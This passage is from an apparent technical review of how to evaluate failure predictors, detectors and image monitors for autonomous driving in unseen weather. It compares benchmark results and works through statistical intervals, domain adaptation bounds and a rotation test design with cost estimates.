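| Daytime fog | 33.5 | 58.3 |
| Rain at dusk | 28.2 | 65.9 |
| Rain at night | 16.6 | 49.9 |

Rain at dusk was the second-hardest unseen condition in 2022, when it halved the detector's score, but it is the easiest in the 2026 results, where it lowers the score by only 13%. Both methods were tested on the same images, so the change in ranking must come from the detectors. It seems to come mainly from the encoder, since a detector that used DINOv2 without adapting it also did best in rain at dusk, with a score of 60.8.

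The order of the conditions in the 2026 column is less informative about the weather itself, because the foggy and rainy images show different streets and vehicles. The higher score for rain at dusk therefore doesn't prove that fog is harder to see through. *RT-SDGOD* (2026), which tests real-time detectors, describes fog and clear nights as milder changes than the two rainy conditions. That description fits the 2022 scores but not those in *GIFT*, where fog is harder than rain at dusk.

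Rain at night is still the hardest condition for both methods, and much recent progress has been in that condition. *VFM4SDG* (2026) reports that features from pretrained networks helped most in rain at night, adding about 11 points. *RT-SDGOD* gained 5.5 points in rain at night and 3.6 in rain at dusk, but less than 2 in fog and on clear nights. Detectors without a large pretrained encoder still score far lower. *CD-FKD* (2026), which improves on Faster R-CNN, averages 38.3 over the four unseen conditions, compared with 59.4 for *GIFT*. For another family of detectors, *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) raised the score in rain at night from 24.5 to only 28.1.

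Leaving rain out of training therefore seems to hurt steering less than detection, at least when the rain is moderate. Lane keeping mainly requires seeing the nearby road, whose edges are large and often remain visible. A detector also has to find small, distant objects, which rain and darkness hide sooner. The difference probably disappears in very heavy rain, where the steering networks of Stocco and Calzana could not follow even a familiar track.

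The amount of driving needed to test failure prediction also depends on the held-out condition. The BLIP-2 network of Mallak and Maalouf failed in 0.9% of its drives in winter snow, so a tester would need about 11,000 drives in that condition to collect 100 failures. The network failed in 39.4% of its drives on dry urban roads by day, so about 250 drives would be enough there.

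## What a result in one condition implies for others

Stocco and Tonella tested failure prediction only in rain, but they are confident that their method would also work in snow and fog. They expect both to disturb the camera images much as rain does, "perhaps with different levels of magnitude", and leave testing this to future work. Claiming that the predictor works in unseen conditions generally would require much more evidence.

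### Whether snow and fog act like rain

As the weather gets worse, the autoencoder's error passes the alarm threshold at one intensity, and the driving model steers the car off the road at another. The predictor is useful if the alarm comes first, but not so early that it sounds during long stretches of safe driving. Stocco and Tonella's expectation holds if these two intensities come in the same order in snow and fog as in rain, and are about as close together.

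An alarm that comes before failures in rain may not do so in fog, even if the images look similar. Suppose that in rain the alarm starts at 5,000 particles per second and the car fails at 6,000. In fog, the car might fail at 900 while the alarm starts only at 1,200, so any failure between those levels would come without a warning. The "levels of magnitude" therefore matter, because the threshold comes from sunny driving and stays the same in all weather. The alarm is also less certain to work in fog, because rain and snow add small, sharp details that an autoencoder can't copy, whereas fog removes detail and may leave an image that is easier to copy.

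The evidence is mixed on whether images from different weather conditions are similar. *LiDSeg* found that fog, rain and snow change an image's colours in similar ways. In *A-BDD*, a weather classifier classified much of the artificial rain as fog, but the mildest of those images were closer to real rain than to real fog on a separate measure of image similarity.

The original SelfOracle study, by Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, included drives in snow and fog, as did later tests of failure predictors. *ThirdEye* added ten drives each in rain, fog and snow. Both studies give only combined scores, as do Grewal and colleagues, and a combined score can hide a complete failure in one kind of weather. SelfOracle's recall of 62% three seconds ahead in milder weather could mean 62% in each kind of weather or, if each kind had equally many failures, 93% in rain and snow and none in fog.

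Rescoring the existing recordings by condition would require no new driving, but the results would be imprecise. The 51 drives in bad weather or darkness in *ThirdEye* produced about 119 failures, or 2.3 per drive. At that rate, ten drives in fog would produce about 23 failures. If the predictor caught 18 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 58% to 90%, even if the failures were independent.

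*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) reports results separately for each condition, but it measures how well monitors recognise unfamiliar images, not how well they predict failures. Each monitor uses a pretrained encoder to turn an image into a list of features. A second network, called a normalizing flow, learns how common each combination of features is in the training images, which show clear weather. The table gives the share of images from real fog, night, rain and snow that each monitor wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images.

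| Encoder | Rain | Snow | Average of four conditions | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, SwinB version | 35% | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| CLIP, RN50x64 version | 22% | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 25% | 5% | 13% | 25% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 version | 58% | 28% | 41% | 58% |

Rain was the hardest condition to recognise for seven of the eight encoders in the main comparison. A good result in rain would therefore be encouraging for snow, at least for recognising the weather. But results can also vary within one condition. The Grounding DINO monitor accepted 35% of the real rain images but none of the artificial ones with drops on the lens, and 36% of images with light artificial fog but none with heavier fog.

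Rain may be easier for self-driving cars than fog or night. In *survAIval*, people drove a simulated car using the output of a network that labels the camera image. When the network was trained only in clear weather, they could still drive in rain, but driving in fog or at night became risky. The network's overlap score for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.1 in both of those conditions. If steering networks behave similarly, a car that copes with rain could still fail in fog.

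Neither study tested both parts of Stocco and Tonella's expectation, the car's driving and the monitor's warnings. Together they suggest that rain isn't representative of other weather, since it can be unusually hard for a monitor and unusually easy for the network that interprets the road.

### Many frames, one condition

Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella recorded about 656,000 images in darkness and bad weather, or roughly 94,000 for each of the seven conditions. The images for each condition come from nine runs, one for each combination of three driving models and three tracks. Consecutive images in a run are nearly identical, so the images provide less evidence about a condition such as rain than their number suggests.

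A standard formula gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per run, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two images from the same run. With n = 94,000 and nine runs, m is about 10,400. A correlation of 0.1 makes the images equivalent to about 90 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them equivalent to 18. These figures are too high, because the nine runs share three tracks and three driving models.

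Results in the same weather can differ considerably between tracks. In Stocco and Tonella's rain tests, the original SelfOracle autoencoder caught 100% of failures on the Lake track, 61% on Mountain and 36% on Jungle. Each track had its own driving model and autoencoder, so the scenery may not be the only cause.

More tracks and more runs would give a better estimate of performance in rain, but they wouldn't show how much performance varies from rain to snow to fog. Suppose a tester wants to know the average score across many conditions and tests C of them, with R runs in each. If B is the variance between conditions and W the variance between runs in the same condition, the variance of the tester's average is

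variance = B / C + W / (C × R)

Adding runs without adding conditions reduces only the error caused by variation between runs. If scores vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 13 points and between runs with a standard deviation of 10, a hundred runs in rain estimate the average across all conditions with a standard error of 13 points. Spreading the same hundred runs evenly over four randomly chosen conditions reduces the standard error to 6.6 points.

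With one condition, the tester can't estimate B, because the usual formula for sample variance divides by the number of conditions minus one, which is zero.

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Semantic Depth Cloud Mapping and Multi-agent* (2022) comes closer to treating the condition as the unit of analysis. It reports the average and standard deviation of each driving model's scores across CARLA's fourteen weather presets. Because each model had only one run per preset, that standard deviation mixes differences between kinds of weather with ordinary differences between runs. Repeating the runs in each preset would separate the two. For example, if the fourteen scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated runs in the same weather had a standard deviation of 8, the weather would account for √(10² − 8²), or 6 points.

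### An interval from four conditions

The driving results of Mallak and Maalouf show how uncertain an estimate from a few conditions can be. Four of the average drops in success they report are 31.15% for urban roads, 31.00% for night, 10.27% for animals and 6.86% for rain. These four drops have a mean of 19.8% and a sample standard deviation of 13.1%.

Two different intervals are of interest. One is for the average drop across all conditions of this kind, and the other is for the drop in a single new condition:

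average drop: mean ± t × s × √(1/n)

new condition: mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For n = 4 and 95% intervals, t is 3.18. The interval for the average drop is then about −1 to 41, and the interval for the drop in a new condition is about −27 to 66. A negative value would mean that the car drove better than in its training condition. The second interval is the relevant one for someone about to drive in a new condition, such as snow.

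If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, testing more conditions would change the intervals as follows.

| Conditions tested | 95% interval for the average drop | 95% interval for a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| 4 | −1 to 41 | −27 to 66 |
| 10 | 10 to 29 | −11 to 51 |
| 20 | 14 to 26 | −8 to 48 |

As more conditions are tested, the interval for their average keeps shrinking, but the interval for a new condition soon stops getting much narrower because conditions differ from one another. Running more drives in the same conditions helps even less. Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 drives per condition, so a success rate of 93% has a margin of about 5 points either way. Ten thousand drives per condition would cut that margin to half a point but wouldn't change how much the conditions differ.

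These intervals are only an illustration. The formulas assume that the four changes are a random sample, but people chose them, and only two concern weather or light. Each drop is also an average over a different set of networks and roads. Such a sample can mislead. Two other drops in the same study, 67.4% from night to day and 84.6% from autumn to spring, lie outside the interval for a new condition. Including all eight single changes raises the mean from 19.8 to 32 and the standard deviation from 13 to 29.

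### The Ben-David bound

Learning theory offers a different way to reason about a new condition. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) derived a limit on the error of a classifier that learns in one set of circumstances, the source, and works in another, the target. As *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) writes it, with slightly different symbols,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

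For a failure predictor, h is the rule that predicts from an image whether a failure is coming. The source S could be driving in sun and the target T driving in snow.

- e_T(h) is the predictor's error rate in snow, which the tester wants to know.
- e_S(h) is its error rate in sunshine, which the tester can measure.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two conditions. It is based on how often two predictors of the same type disagree. If some pair disagrees on 5% of sunny images and 45% of snowy ones, ½ d is at least 0.40.
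- λ is the lowest total error, in sun and snow together, that any single predictor of this type could achieve.

If the source error were 2%, ½ d were 40% and λ were 5%, the predictor would be wrong on at most 47% of snowy images.

To estimate the divergence, the tester needs images of snow but no record of failures. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart and measure its error. An error of 50% means the classifier is guessing, so the estimated divergence is zero. If the classifier is almost always right, ½ d is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of nearly 100%. A classifier would probably tell sunny images from heavy snow very easily, so the bound would barely limit the possible error rate in snow, even with plenty of snowy images.

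Estimating λ is harder, because the tester must also know which snowy images came before a failure. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes this term in such bounds as impossible to estimate without target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires some labelled target data. For a condition that nobody has sampled, the tester knows only the error in sunshine and can't evaluate the bound without the other two terms.

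In these terms, Stocco and Tonella expect a small divergence between rain and snow, but a small divergence does not determine λ. On a real road, a car might take a wet bend safely but slide off the same bend in snow. If the camera images looked alike, no predictor that relied on them could be right in both cases, so λ would be large even though the divergence was small.

The bound also assumes the target is a fixed set of images. But in a closed-loop test, the car's driving affects what its cameras record, so a different driving model can produce a different target even in the same snowfall.

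### Conditions drawn from a common distribution

Domain generalisation aims to prepare a system for conditions from which it has no data. To prove anything about such conditions, researchers need an assumption that connects them to the known ones. Blanchard and colleagues (2011) assume that every condition, including the new one, is drawn independently from the same distribution of conditions, and that individual examples are then drawn from each condition.

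Under this assumption, results from several conditions provide some evidence about the next one, and the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the number of conditions rather than the number of images. The two intervals also require this assumption.

A list such as sun, night, rain, snow and fog is not a random sample, and there is no obvious population of weather types to draw one from. A company could come closer by recording a car's drives on, say, 200 randomly chosen days in one city. Those days would be a fair sample of the city's conditions, so holding out whole days would give a reasonable estimate of how well failure prediction would work on another day there.

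Even an estimate from randomly chosen days would mostly concern common conditions. Weather that occurs on one day in a thousand has an 82% chance of being absent from 200 random days. The estimate also wouldn't apply to a different climate, or to wildfire smoke if no wildfire had occurred. To test rare dangers, a tester has to choose conditions deliberately, so the sample is no longer random.

### What rotation adds

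A tester who holds out each of five conditions in turn can see how much the five scores vary and which condition is hardest. This would reveal, for example, a predictor that warns of most failures in rain, snow and fog but misses most of them at night.

The five scores are not independent, however, because any two of the training sets share three of their four conditions. For example, the networks train on sun, night and fog both when rain is held out and when snow is. If the night recordings are poor, they affect four of the five systems and may lower all four scores together. The interval formulas don't account for this dependence, so their intervals could be too narrow.

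Holding out each of the five weather conditions in turn tests five systems, each trained on the other four. After the test, a developer would normally train a final system on all five conditions, and it may behave differently from the ones tested. The test also covers only the conditions on the list, so good scores on all five are weak evidence about how well failures would be predicted in other conditions, such as a sandstorm.

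To answer the question they left open, Stocco and Tonella could run their sunny-weather networks in snow and fog as well. This would test their expectation directly and require no new training. Rotating the held-out condition would instead test how a system trained on several conditions copes with one more.

### A sounder design and its cost

A more informative test would include these steps:

1. Hold out each condition in turn, and train the driving model and the predictor at least three times for each, starting from different random numbers.
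2. Drive in the held-out condition at several fixed intensities, with several runs at each.
3. Count correct warnings, missed failures, false alarms and safe windows separately for every condition, intensity and track.
4. Report the worst condition beside the average.
5. Calculate intervals by treating whole runs, not frames, as the units.

Training the network several times matters because Codevilla and colleagues found large differences between separately trained copies of the same driving network. With only one training run, a tester could mistake the effects of an unlucky run for those of difficult weather.

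A report should include the result for the worst condition because monitors with similar averages can differ widely there. In tests by Keser and colleagues, the Grounding DINO monitor wrongly accepted 12% of images on average over the four conditions, and the two CLIP monitors each accepted 13%. In their worst conditions, the rates were 35% for Grounding DINO and 23% and 25% for the CLIP monitors. Someone who drives mostly in rain would prefer either CLIP monitor.

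When scores are noisy, the worst condition's score is often low partly through bad luck. A few new runs in that condition would show whether the result holds up. Adding conditions to a test also tends to make the worst score worse, so the worst scores from two studies that test different conditions aren't directly comparable.

One way to calculate the intervals is to resample runs. From 20 runs in fog, for example, a program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the recall from all the failures in the chosen runs. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because each run stays whole, five crashes at the same bend don't count as five independent tests. If several trained copies of the networks were tested, the program should first draw copies and then runs within each copy. With only three copies or a handful of runs, the interval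 still tends to be too narrow.

The amount of training is manageable for small networks. On Stocco and Tonella's three tracks, a single split needs three pairs of networks. A full rotation needs 15 pairs, or 45 if each is trained three times. Grewal and colleagues trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 for their ensembles, and calculating the uncertainty scores for their whole study took 11.5 days.

| | Single split | Rotation, trained three times |
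|---|---|---|
| Driving models | 3 | 45 |
| Autoencoders | 3 | 45 |
| Test runs, one at each of ten intensities | 30 | 450 |
| Driving time at three minutes per run | 1.5 hours | 22.5 hours |

These figures exclude the runs in supported conditions and any tuning, and nested tuning would require training many more networks. Collecting the training data could be the larger part of the work. Matching Stocco and Tonella's ten sunny laps per track at night and in rain, snow and fog would take another 120 laps, unless the simulator can redraw the sunny laps in other weather and reuse their steering commands.

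Training 15 or 45 versions of a driving model with billions of parameters may be impractical. A developer could keep a pretrained encoder fixed and retrain only the smaller network that uses its features, although the encoder was probably trained on every kind of weather on the list. The developer could also hold out only two or three conditions that differ strongly, such as night and fog. That gives a poor estimate of the variation between conditions but would still reveal a predictor that works in only one of them.

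A single split is enough when the question concerns only the condition held out. If a company has no rainy training data and wants to know whether its alarm works in rain, it should test in rain, and results from snow would add little. A single split can also disprove the claim that a predictor works in every unseen condition, if the predictor misses most failures in the one held out, but a good result there can't prove the claim.

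A test in rain can show which of two predictors works better in rain. It can therefore answer, for rain, Stocco and Tonella's main question, which was whether retraining made their predictor lose its ability to warn of failures. However, the better predictor in rain may be worse in other conditions. The RN50x64 version of CLIP accepted fewer rain images than Grounding DINO, 22% against 35%, but in another condition it accepted 23% while Grounding DINO accepted only 2%.
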